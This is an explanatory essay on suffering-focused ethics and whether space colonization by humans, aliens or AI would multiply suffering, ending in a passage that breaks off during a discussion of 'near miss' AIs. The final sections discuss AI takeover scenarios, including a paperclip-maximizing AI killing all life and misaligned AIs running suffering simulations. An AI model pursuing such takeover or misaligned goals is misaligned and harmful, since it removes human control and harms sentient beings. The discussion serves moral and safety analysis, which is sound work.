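# Suffering-focused views on space colonization by humans, aliens and AI, and on averting AI takeover

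## Why do suffering-focused thinkers expect space colonization to multiply suffering?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. On some of these views, a given amount of suffering outweighs a larger amount of happiness; on others, no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. People who hold such views have thought a good deal about settling other planets and star systems, because it could raise the number of sentient beings by many orders of magnitude. They mostly see that prospect as a danger, while many other writers on the long-term future see it as a reason for hope.

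Much of their thinking comes from Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer who writes on ethics and animal welfare, and from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute he helped start in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. CLR's primary ethical focus, according to its *About us* page, is reducing involuntary suffering.

These writers worry about s-risks (short for "suffering risks"), which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) distinguishes them from existential risks, which cover human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. For example, it would be an s-risk if 10^25 miserable beings came to exist in a future that already held 10^35 happy ones, even though few people would say that humanity had lost its potential when happy beings outnumbered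 miserable ones by ten billion to one.

Lukas Gloor, who has written for CLR, distinguishes s-risks by action, vast suffering that our descendants or creations would cause, from s-risks by omission, vast suffering elsewhere that they would fail to prevent. If humanity died out and left no AI or other Earth-born civilization behind, only s-risks by omission would remain. Gloor thinks these risks probably matter less, because the observable universe looks so empty. On that reasoning, people who mainly want less suffering have more to lose than to gain from colonization.

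### Why the worst futures weigh most

Gloor calls these views "downside-focused", a term for any value system whose main priority in practice is making bad outcomes less likely. Whether a view qualifies depends partly on facts about the world. Someone who cares only somewhat more about suffering than about happiness might still work on creating happiness if that turned out to be much easier. Gloor roughly guesses that a view becomes downside-focused once preventing extreme suffering counts as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

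To show what such a view implies, Gloor compared four imagined futures of equal length. In "business as usual", suffering exists only on Earth, where life continues as it does now, including poverty, disease, factory farming and wild animals that die young. In "astronomical suffering", colonization produces an immense population with little or no happiness, in which 90% of beings suffer at medium intensity and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably. The other two are paradises without suffering, a "small" one confined to Earth and an "astronomical" one across many galaxies.

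Almost everyone would rank these futures in a similar order, but people disagree about how much better or worse each is than the others. Those who prize the creation of happy lives consider the astronomical paradise far better than everything else, including the small paradise. On downside-focused views, business as usual and the two paradises are fairly close in value, because the present world contains very little suffering compared with what a populated galaxy could hold, and astronomical suffering is far worse than all three.

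Gloor illustrated the consequence with made-up probabilities, giving business as usual and astronomical suffering a 10% chance each. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise. A second project would shift one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual. The second project prevents more suffering if the astronomical future contains more than eleven times as much suffering as the present world. A future that spans galaxies would contain far more than that.

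This argument holds even if the worst future is unlikely. Gloor expects outcomes as bad as "astronomical suffering" to be very rare, and most futures with a lot of suffering to contain some happiness too. But if 1% of an astronomically large, mostly happy population lived in constant misery, a strongly downside-focused person would rank that future well below today's world, while people who prize happy lives would still rank it close to the best.

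### Tomasik's case

Those comparisons show why a terrible future in space would matter so much, but not that colonization would bring more suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), Tomasik argued that it probably would, even with humans in charge, and gave four ways this could happen.

The first reason is that colonization could spread wild-animal suffering. Most animals born in nature die soon afterwards, often painfully, and taking ecosystems to other worlds would repeat that pattern there. Settlers might terraform planets (make them habitable), and enthusiasts might seed life across the galaxy with small capsules of organisms (directed panspermia). Tomasik did not treat terraforming as the main worry, because it would take thousands of years and digital minds, which would not need terraformed planets, should arrive well before it was finished.

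Simulations worry him more. A civilization with enormous computing power might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what sorts of aliens exist, or explore the range of possible minds out of scientific curiosity. It might also simulate battles in fine detail to plan for war. If the simulated creatures are detailed enough to feel pain, these simulations would create real suffering as a by-product.

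Suffering could arise even if nobody sets out to simulate a creature. A suffering subroutine is a process inside a larger computer system that can itself suffer. Tomasik's example is the reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards and penalties. Such programs may be very useful inside large AI systems, and some may resemble the pain mechanisms of animal brains closely enough to count as suffering. Those who run them for profit or power might not care about that suffering.

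The list ends with sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet. Tomasik finds it plausible that some unexpected discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy will account for most future suffering. Such discoveries could also be good, but he is pessimistic because a discovery that lets people create fewer minds usually also lets them create more, and most people favour creating more.

The underlying argument is about how much energy a civilization could use. Life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy; Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilization that collected most of a star's energy could run far more computation than biology ever has. Total suffering is the energy in use multiplied by the suffering per unit of energy, so if energy use grew a billionfold, suffering per unit would have to fall more than a billionfold for the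 total to go down. Tomasik therefore expected suffering to increase even if every reachable planet already held suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them, both of which he considered unlikely.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that computation can produce minds that suffer. If digital processes cannot suffer, suffering per unit of energy might fall to nearly nothing, and only the biological items on the list would remain. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, called digital suffering philosophically controversial. Gloor argues that the scale is so large that even a 5% credence in artificial sentience leaves a great deal of expected suffering.

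In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out that natural selection may have made pain more intense than pleasure for reasons that would not apply to designed minds. One injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. Engineers would not face this pressure, and with a little concern they might give most digital workers pleasant lives. This is a serious reply for anyone who weighs happiness against suffering. It is weaker against Tomasik, for whom happiness in some subroutines does not make up for suffering in others.

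Overall, Tomasik thought there was about a 70% chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. He reached this figure by personal judgement rather than calculation. It doesn't count happiness or other goods, which he agreed colonization would plausibly increase, so someone could accept the 70% and still welcome colonization. It also doesn't cover how much suffering would increase or decrease. One of his main reasons for doubt was that aliens might colonize the same space if humans did not.

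He did not conclude that anyone should try to stop colonization, because he thought such an attempt would almost certainly fail and give its supporters a bad name. He preferred a bargain in which enthusiasts get to colonize space and, in return, give more weight to preventing suffering.

War would be another source of suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply in the journal *Futures*, summarizes a 2018 argument by the philosopher Émile Torres that settlers would split into many species with clashing traditions, live in permanent fear of one another and often fight. The reply counters that aggression comes from natural selection and posthuman minds could shed it, that distance gives defenders an overwhelming advantage, and that settlers would have little reason to plunder each other when billions of stars are undefended. It adds that the same diversity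 would arise on Earth, where enemies are closer. The points about distance are more convincing than the forecast of posthuman psychology. Most of the mechanisms Tomasik describes would cause suffering even without war.

### Could colonists relieve more suffering than they cause?

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", journeys to other worlds to relieve the suffering already there. If those worlds contain enough suffering, human space colonization might seem good even to someone who cares only about suffering.

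Tomasik likes the idea of missions to rescue alien life but doubts that they will achieve much. Nobody has found extraterrestrial life, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want alien habitats left alone, and others might not want to pay for the mission. Spreading life is also easier than rescuing it, since a capsule of microbes is simpler to build than a probe that can reform an ecosystem.

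Brauner and Grosse-Holz defended a broader version of the hope. With more knowledge, people might discover that the universe is already full of things they care about, perhaps including processes in basic physics, and might be able to improve the condition of those things. The two authors quantified this possibility using inputs they called "wild guesses". They assumed a 20% chance that the universe is full of such things, and that altruists would then spend 25% of their resources on relieving what is bad in it. They also assumed that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on "anti-altruistic" ones, meaning aims directly opposed to what we would value on reflection, and that a unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create.

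The share of these resources that relieves suffering is then 20% × 25% × (1 − 1/40), or about 5%. The share that creates it is 1/40, or 2.5%. The resulting ratio of about two to one is meant as an upper bound, because the universe might not contain enough suffering to use all the resources available for relieving it.

Anthony DiGiovanni accepted every input except the 40:1 ratio. He argued that 10:1 was the most one could justify, because beings who spread successfully will tend to value the spread of life, so some of what they regard as help will increase extreme suffering. At 10:1, the same formula gives about 4.5% for relief and 10% for creation, which reverses the conclusion. The two sides balance at 21:1, and nobody has evidence that could show whether the true ratio is higher or lower. The conclusion is also sensitive to the 20% chance, since cutting it to 10% brings relief slightly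 below creation even at 40:1.

A bigger problem is that the formula includes only the suffering that people create on purpose and omits suffering that arises as a by-product of other aims. Almost everything on Tomasik's list is a by-product. DiGiovanni's lower ratio accounts for some of this suffering, but only the part that comes from misguided altruism. It leaves out the suffering subroutines of a business that cares about neither side. The estimate therefore gives suffering-focused people a reason to hope that survival has an upside, which DiGiovanni grants, but very little reason to think that the upside outweighs the downside.

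Humans who survive might eventually relieve the suffering of Earth's wild animals, which would continue if humans went extinct. DiGiovanni weighs this against a 0.0001% chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that chance adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, which equals the amount humans would remove by ending all such suffering on Earth. The argument therefore depends on the scale being far larger than a million Earths. DiGiovanni considers a million conservative because the local supercluster of galaxies has around 10^13 stars.

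### Could our descendants decide later?

The argument from option value seems to give even a pessimist a reason to keep humanity going. Colonization may look bad today, but later generations will know more. If they survive, they can still choose not to colonize space, whereas extinction removes the choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who favour reducing extinction risk, nevertheless found the argument weak. Future people would have to do better than we do at holding good values, predicting what colonization would bring, and acting on both despite strong economic incentives not to. They would also have to coordinate well enough that no group set off alone. People who managed all that would probably colonize space fairly humanely if they did go. The worst futures would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back for moral reasons.

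In their made-up example, good agents' ability to decide against colonizing adds little value. On a view concerned mainly with preventing bad things, colonization by indifferent agents is worth −100 and colonization by good agents −10. If the two are equally likely, the average is −55. If the good agents change their minds and stay home, their −10 becomes 0, but the average rises only to −50 because colonization by indifferent agents is still worth −100.

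Gloor, writing from the suffering-focused side, also concluded that the advice to leave the problem to wise and modest altruists applies only where help is least needed, because most of the bad futures have already been avoided if such people end up in control. Gloor worries that things will pass a point of no return before anyone has reflected carefully. DiGiovanni suggested this could happen if settlement begins before humanity has thought its values through, since the distances between colonies may make it very hard for them to agree on anything afterwards. It could also happen if AI systems take control from humans.

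Human survival still has some option value. Gloor allows that our descendants might learn that s-risks by omission are larger than they now appear, in which case a careful civilization would have substantial suffering to prevent. That possibility is a reason for a suffering-focused person to be less certain that survival is bad, but it is far from sufficient reason to make survival the priority.

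### Does suffering count for more than happiness?

Many people would accept Tomasik's forecast of how much suffering there would be and still want to colonize space, because they expect the happiness to be greater. They usually hold a symmetric view, on which happiness and suffering of equal intensity count equally and the best world has the most happiness minus suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed such a view for much of their argument. But they agreed that on a strongly "disvalue-focused" view, where preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones, adding more sentient beings to an otherwise empty universe looks bad.

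DiGiovanni's main argument against symmetry is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. It involves two possible worlds. In the first, everyone is very happy and nobody suffers. The second contains a much larger number of people whose lives are pure suffering, along with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as the population with lives barely worth living is large enough.

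Suppose a happy world holds 10 billion people at +100 each, for a total of one trillion. Another world holds 100 billion people at −100 each, for a total of minus ten trillion, plus some mildly contented people at +0.01 each. Once there are more than 1.1 quadrillion of these contented people, the second world has the higher total, despite its 100 billion tormented lives. Any amount of torment can be outweighed this way by adding enough mildly contented people. DiGiovanni thinks this is reason enough to doubt symmetry, and notes that the trade is no easier to accept if happiness is replaced with knowledge, beauty or justice.

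Moderate suffering-focused views also lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Even if suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, a large enough number of contented people still outweighs the torment. Avoiding this requires holding that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can compensate for it. But that position has the awkward implication that a mediocre world is better than a near-perfect one with an arbitrarily small risk of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni replies that tiny probabilities of enormous goods cause the same kind of problem for symmetric views. Arrhenius also showed that several principles about populations, each very hard to reject alone, cannot all be true together. Every theory therefore has to give something up, so the Very Repugnant Conclusion is a good reason to be less confident in symmetry, but not to be sure of asymmetry.

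For anyone between the extremes, the answer depends on a forecast as well as a moral view. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argued that making humanity more likely to have a future is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in that future exceeds the amount of happiness that person would demand in exchange for a unit of suffering. CLR conceded that the expected ratio is probably above one, perhaps by a good deal. But it rejected as far too high an estimate of 1,000,000 to 1 that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement to do the most good with limited resources) had given in private. Someone who demands 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering would welcome colonization if the expected ratio were 1,000,000 to 1 but oppose it if the ratio were 100 to 1.

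## If humans did not colonize space, would aliens do so, and would that be worse?

So far, the comparison has been between settled space and empty space. But if aliens would settle any region that humans left empty, leaving it empty would mainly change who causes the suffering there. Whether colonization from Earth adds to suffering therefore depends on how likely aliens are to arrive and how much suffering they would cause.

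Let P be the probability that aliens colonize our region of space if no Earth-born civilization does, and let x be the ratio of the suffering they would cause to the suffering colonization from Earth would cause. If colonization from Earth causes 1 unit of suffering, leaving the region open causes P × x units in expectation. Colonization from Earth therefore means less expected suffering only if x > 1/P, which is how DiGiovanni stated the test. If P is 50%, aliens would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as colonization from Earth. If P is 10%, they would have to cause more than ten times as much. Since P can't exceed 1, the test is met only if aliens would cause more suffering than colonization from Earth.

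Timing makes the test harder to pass. DiGiovanni points out that aliens might need billions of years to reach our present level of technology, and meanwhile the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Lukas Finnveden calculated in 2019 that a civilization arising 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume that we could. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested lowering P to allow for this, which in effect makes P the average share of our region that aliens would take.

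### Tomasik's three cases

Tomasik compared human and alien colonization using made-up amounts of suffering, assuming for the sake of argument that humans are kinder than aliens. In the simplest case, humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens 1 unit. Colonization from Earth is then better if P, the probability that aliens would colonize space if humans did not, exceeds 0.5.

But humane values might not last, because competition could erode them or an AI with other goals could replace humans. Tomasik supposed a 50% chance that Earth's expansion loses humane values in a way like these and becomes as bad as the aliens'. The expected suffering is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so P must exceed 0.75. He suspected that 50% was too low, given how often dominant powers on Earth have fallen. At 80%, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

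Aliens could lose control to AI as well. Tomasik's last case assumes that they are as likely to do so as humans, again with a 50% chance. If S_AI is the suffering that such an AI would cause, the two sides compare as follows:

- Colonization from Earth causes 0.5 × S_AI + 0.5 × 0.5.
- Leaving space open causes P × (0.5 × S_AI + 0.5 × 1).

Colonization from Earth is better if P exceeds (S_AI + 0.5)/(S_AI + 1). This threshold is 0.5 if a rogue AI causes no suffering, 0.75 if it causes 1 unit and about 0.92 if it causes 5. It rises because both civilizations run the same risk of a rogue AI, and the worse that outcome is, the less their difference in kindness matters.

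The result is sensitive to the assumption that humans and aliens are equally likely to lose control of AI. Suppose S_AI is 5 and humans lose control half the time, but aliens only 30% of the time. Colonization from Earth then causes 2.75 units and alien colonization 2.2, so it would be better for humans not to colonize space even if aliens were certain to do so instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that humans might be worse at coordinating than intelligent ants, and so more likely to build an AI they can't control, though they don't think such specific judgements are reliable. If aliens were more likely than humans to lose control, the same arithmetic would favour colonization from Earth.

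These formulas also leave out interactions between the two civilizations. Tomasik hoped that humans might persuade aliens to be more humane, or trade with them for mutual benefit, but he also worried that adding another competitor for the same space could be dangerous. Neither effect has been quantified.

### Are humans kinder than aliens?

Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization. One reason is that we seem far more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, probably in part because of parental instincts and trade. But any species that builds advanced technology may need some of the same traits, so the comparison with animals probably exaggerates our advantage over aliens. His other reason is that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. That is a good reason to expect us to prefer human values to alien ones, but not to expect human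 values to lead to less suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly assumed that the values we would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. A human civilization would then probably share more of those values than an alien one, and it would have powerful tools for acting on them. They concluded that people who are pessimistic about human colonization should favour preventing extinction more than they otherwise would, because extinction might lead to something even worse than human colonization.

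Pessimists should change their view somewhat, since human extinction looks worse if aliens might colonize space than if space would stay empty. This is true even if aliens would cause less suffering than humans, because some suffering is still worse than none. But the possibility of aliens only makes preventing extinction look less bad. For preventing extinction to look good, x has to exceed 1/P, and DiGiovanni notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not claim that it does.

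Their algebra even allows x to be below 1. They assumed that an alien future would have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one, but would probably contain less of both, because aliens would mostly care about things that are neither good nor bad by our standards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a human future contains 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while an alien future has half that ratio, 5 to 1. An alien future with the same total of 11 units would contain about 1.8 units of suffering, but one with half that total would contain about 0.9, less than the human future.

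Tomasik gave another reason why humans might cause more suffering than aliens despite being kinder. People who simulate nature, laboratory subjects or pets would tend to simulate creatures like themselves and the animals they know. Those creatures are more likely to suffer in a way that we recognize than those that aliens would simulate. This argument is somewhat weaker if intelligent species tend to develop similar kinds of consciousness, which Tomasik considers moderately likely.

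Human history gives mixed evidence about whether aliens would be worse than us. DiGiovanni counts in our favour that people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals. Against us are the rapid growth of factory farming, the genocides of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and a tendency towards planned aggression that is unusual among primates. But without an alien civilisation to compare ourselves with, nobody knows whether our record is better or worse than average.

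Jim Buhler argued in 2023 that our starting values may matter less than the competition to settle space. Suppose two groups both want to fill the stars with happy beings, but only one also cares about suffering. That group has to spend time and resources on avoiding suffering, and may hesitate to expand at all. The other can expand as fast as possible and, other things being equal, ends up with more territory. The same could happen between rival factions within one civilization or between civilizations that started far apart. The largest civilizations would then tend to care little about suffering, whether they began with humans or aliens, and x would be close to 1.

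Buhler argues that compassionate settlers couldn't claim territory first and leave all concern for suffering until later, because some precautions can't wait. Settlers who use suffering subroutines during the expansion cause that suffering straight away, and they need to prepare for conflict with another civilization before they meet it. This is a good reason to think compassion would be some disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the disadvantage would be large enough to decide the race. If even a cautious civilization can travel at close to the speed of light, a ruthless one can't go much faster. Selection within a civilization would also have little time to work if one government or AI fixed its values early on. Buhler is very unsure how strong the effect is.

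None of these arguments gives a number for x. There is a modest case that humans are kinder than average, but Buhler's argument and Tomasik's point about familiar minds both weaken it. Justifying a value of 2, as in Tomasik's simplest case, would take much stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

### How likely are aliens to come?

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, although there are billions of trillions of stars in the observable universe. One explanation is that complex life needs a rare combination of conditions, in which case P is low. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) supports this view. Earlier researchers had often multiplied single best guesses for quantities such as the fraction of planets where life begins, and the results suggested a galaxy full of civilizations. The paper instead accounts for the uncertainty in each quantity,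 and finds a large probability of little or no alien life even with the optimistic estimates in the literature.

Tomasik likewise found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that aliens would colonize the region we could reach. Because 75% is the threshold in his second case, he leaned towards thinking that, on those assumptions, colonization from Earth would add to suffering.

Robin Hanson and three co-authors argue that expanding civilizations are common. If life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilization, most civilizations should arise much later than ours did. They explain our early arrival by proposing that some civilizations expand rapidly and stop new ones from arising in the space they take, so any species that appears has to appear early. Hanson calls these civilizations "grabby", and estimated in *An Adventure* (2021), a blog post announcing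 the model, that they probably already control over a third of the universe. We don't see them because a species like ours can only arise in a place they haven't reached, and where they expand fast enough, they arrive soon after their light does.

Finnveden reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on the self-indication assumption. This assumption treats our own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers like us exist, so it favours a universe where civilizations are common, but not so common that one would have reached us by now. On this basis, Finnveden estimated that aliens will on average have taken 95% of the reachable universe before settlers from Earth could get there. Of the remaining 5%, other civilizations would eventually take about 70% if we did not, and the rest would stay empty. Only that 5% matters for the test, because aliens would take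 the other 95% whether or not humans colonized space.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of principle. Tristan Cook combined and extended these models in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). Using the self-indication assumption, Cook found it almost certain that our descendants could one day meet many grabby civilizations. Cook also applied the self-sampling assumption, on which we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. With the same data, this gave about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in the region we could ever affect.

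That second result conflicts with Hanson's, even though Hanson's team had implicitly used the self-sampling assumption too. The difference depends largely on whether advanced life can arise on planets around red dwarfs and other stars that live much longer than the Sun. If it can, most civilizations should arise in the distant future, and our early arrival needs an explanation like Hanson's; otherwise, we aren't especially early. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk model, someone certain that such planets are habitable should expect grabby civilizations after all. Astronomers may one day determine whether they are habitable, but more data would not settle whether to reason by the self-sampling assumption or another principle.

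### What if aliens would take most of what we left?

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that one could reasonably assign a 90% chance to aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise settle. Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect. Maxime Riché quotes both in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), the first in a series of posts on how much difference it would make if humanity never colonized space.

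Later in the series, Riché estimated that if humanity never claimed the resources it would have used, other civilizations would recover at least 84% of them. Riché derived this figure from Cook's simulations by measuring areas on a published graph, which gave an average of about 16% left unused. Finnveden's model gave a more cautious figure of 64% recovered.

Both figures rely on evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. On this theory, your choice is evidence of what your exact copies elsewhere in a vast universe choose, so it carries more weight in universes with more copies, where civilizations tend to be common. Counting only the effects that a choice causes gives much lower figures, and on that approach Riché considers the idea that others would take most of our resources largely wrong.

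If these percentages represent the average share of our region that aliens would take, they can replace P in the test. The thresholds for x below are calculated from Riché's figures.

| What a choice counts for | Underlying model | Share recovered | x must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it causes | Finnveden | At most 1% | 100 or more |
| Only what it causes | Cook | At most 50% | 2 or more |
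| Also what it indicates about exact copies | Finnveden | 64% | 1.56 |
| Also what it indicates about exact copies | Cook | 84% | 1.19 |

If aliens would recover 84% of the resources humans left unused, they would need to cause only about 19% more suffering per unit of resources than we would for colonization from Earth to be the better option. Someone who accepts this estimate and thinks humans are noticeably kinder than aliens could reasonably want humans to go first. But if aliens would cause as much suffering per unit of resources as we would, there would be 16% less suffering without human colonization, because 16% of the resources would go unused. Riché also guessed that some stars would burn out before latecomers arrived, which would lower the recovered share to about 79% and raise the threshold from 19% to 27% more suffering.

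Evidential reasoning also gives suffering-focused people a reason to favour restraint. Tomasik noted that if our decisions are correlated with those of alien civilizations, they are slightly more likely to stay home if we do. He thought the effect was probably weak, but anyone who relies on a correlation with distant copies to reach the 84% can't easily ignore it altogether.

### Replacements from Earth

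Colonizers might also come from Earth, if human survivors rebuild after a catastrophe or another species evolves. Gloor guessed that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay colonization. On that guess, preventing all of them would make colonization just 10–20% more likely. The delay hardly matters unless it lasts for millions of years, so the main question is whether the second attempt would involve more suffering than the first.

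Gloor thought it probably would, though without much confidence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz feared that survivors might have worse values and might develop powerful AI in an arms race over scarce resources. Preventing a catastrophe therefore makes colonization more likely but also more likely to go well, and these effects pull in opposite directions for someone who cares only about suffering. Gloor tentatively judged the first effect to be larger, but argued that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk and should look for ways to reduce suffering that others can support.

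If no humans survived, another species would have hundreds of millions of years to develop technology before Earth became uninhabitable. In a passage that Riché quotes, Tomasik guessed that this species would probably be less compassionate than humans. Bonobos might do better than humans, but chimpanzees or killer whales might do much worse. Simon Knutsson, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, suggested to Tomasik that any species would have to learn to cooperate before it could colonize space. Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through a fierce loyalty to its own group that left outsiders unprotected.

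These replacements make it more likely that somebody will settle the region. MacAskill thought one could also reasonably put the chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth at 90%. If every such species colonized space, and its chances were independent of the aliens', the region would have only about a 1% chance of staying empty. If other civilizations would also be about as good or bad as ours, as MacAskill's example supposes, human extinction would change the total amount of suffering very little. Riché concludes that people who accept such assumptions should worry less about whether Earth produces a spacefaring civilization and more about what that civilization values.

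## Would a misaligned AI cause more suffering than a human-controlled future?

In the popular picture of AI takeover, an AI kills all life on Earth and then mines other planets for materials, ending both suffering and happiness wherever it goes. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips can't suffer, so a universe full of them might seem safe to someone who cares only about suffering. If this picture were right, the suffering that a misaligned AI would cause (S_AI) would be close to zero.

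Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, replied that a paperclip-making AI would also need robots to build its factories, and virtual scientists and engineers to improve its technology and plan its expansion. It would probably run experiments, and simulate brains and ecosystems that are too complex to understand from simple models. Some of these minds might suffer, and the AI would have no reason of its own to prevent it.

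Tomasik finds it plausible that a robot that avoids danger roughly as animals do would feel something like fear or stress. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, add that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution produced it. They also suggest why an AI's workers might feel pain but little pleasure. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks might have little need for them to play. This is speculative, and if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, few of the AI's processes might suffer.

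Tomasik also gave a good reason to expect less suffering. Building a factory on an unfamiliar planet takes adaptable intelligence, but running it may take only simple machines that repeat fixed steps, without hunger, predators or conflict. He also cited the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might not be conscious. In humans, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention, and very little would be new to a superintelligence. A few minds would still have to supervise the factories, do research and prepare for aliens, but most of the AI's activity might be mechanical.

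The AI's simulations would probably also be inexact, because simulating a planet exactly seems to require a computer at least as large as the planet. They could still contain suffering if they simplified the rocks and oceans but kept the organisms detailed.

An AI with a less demanding goal may do more research. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) compared the paperclip maximizer with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. The maximizer makes fewer paperclips whenever it spends resources on something else. The protector needs few of a galaxy's resources for anything else, so it can use them to run enormous numbers of simulations to look for threats. An AI whose only goal was its own reward signal would be in a similar position. A goal that sounds modest could therefore lead to more suffering than the maximizer's, although Gloor noted that a protector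 might be easier to bargain with.

### Tomasik's made-up estimates

Tomasik estimated how much suffering a typical rogue AI and a human-controlled future would each cause, in arbitrary units. He called the numbers made up and warned of "huge error bars". The table shows his two lists side by side, with totals that he did not calculate.

| Source of suffering | Misaligned AI | Human-controlled future |
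|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Extreme behaviour | 10 | – |
| Preserved wildlife | – | 0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | – | 3 |
| Simulations valued for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadism | – | 15 |
| Expanding physics | 100 | 70 |
| New ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

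"Expanding physics" is the possibility that an advanced civilization could make the universe larger, longer-lasting or able to hold more computation. "Extreme behaviour" covers projects humans would consider crazy, such as an AI spending every available resource searching for undiscovered physics that would serve its goal.

Tomasik gave the human-controlled future some lower estimates of suffering because humans have empathy. People already try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals, so he expected human experiments to cause less suffering than an AI's. Some people might also object to creating new regions of the universe where past atrocities would happen again. Tomasik credited only the human-controlled future with unforeseen ways to reduce suffering.

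But humans are more interested in creating minds. A paperclip lasts a long time once made, while a pleasant experience continues only while a computer runs it. Human values are also more varied than paperclip production, so serving them may take more sentient subroutines, even if people design each one more humanely. The entry of 100 covers simulations people would want for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious monsters. It also covers suffering that nobody notices, such as spiders eating insects on the ceiling at a simulated party. Tomasik did not expect most of these simulations to contain intense suffering, but there could be so many that the exceptions add up. Humans also get an entry for sadism because he thought they were more sadistic than most AIs, though also more empathetic.

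The human-controlled total is less than 9% higher than the AI's 210, and small changes can make it lower. Halving the 100 for valued simulations lowers it to 178.2. Raising the credit for new ways to reduce suffering from 50 to 70 lowers it to 208.2.

The AI's total is just as uncertain. An AI that wanted to eliminate something, such as cancer, might prefer a smaller universe. Tomasik suggested that the 100 for expanding physics would then become a benefit of about 50, reducing the AI's total to 60. He guessed that such AIs would be less common than maximizers. If nobody can expand physics at all, the totals fall to 110 for the AI and 158.2 for humans. The lists show which assumptions matter, but they give no good reason to think either future would contain more suffering than the other.

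### AI as cause and cure

The outcome of a human-controlled future could depend heavily on what people do with AI. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could cause vast suffering or prevent it. If it held human values and gained lasting control, it could end practices that people might otherwise be unable or unwilling to stop.

Competition is one source of such practices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world where most minds are computer copies of human brains that work constantly. If anxious or unhappy copies were more productive, employers who used them could outcompete everyone else. New technology would also give cruel people more power. They could keep prisoners alive for endless punishment, or fill games with conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. A compassionate AI in control could prevent all of this. Gloor expects that it could still do science, using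 fewer or less detailed simulations and slightly less efficient robots that suffered less.

An AI with broadly good values could still cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that tries to maximize happiness minus suffering. It might colonize space with robots that suffer if designing ones that don't would take longer, since Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay. They also describe an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. Some of these people would almost certainly enjoy cruelty.

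Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, worry more about ordinary values. An AI that faithfully served today's societies might expand factory farming, spread wild-animal suffering, and prevent later generations from reducing either. The best human-controlled futures would probably contain much less suffering than a misaligned AI would cause, but this is weak evidence that the average one would.

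### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that causes great suffering. An AI with a random goal is unlikely to value human-like minds, because they are a tiny fraction of the things a goal could be about. Any it creates will be by-products of its other work. But people who try to give an AI human values may teach it to create human-like minds on purpose. If they also make a mistake about what is good for those minds, the AI could fill galaxies with people who live badly.

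Tomasik gave two examples in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds brains prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

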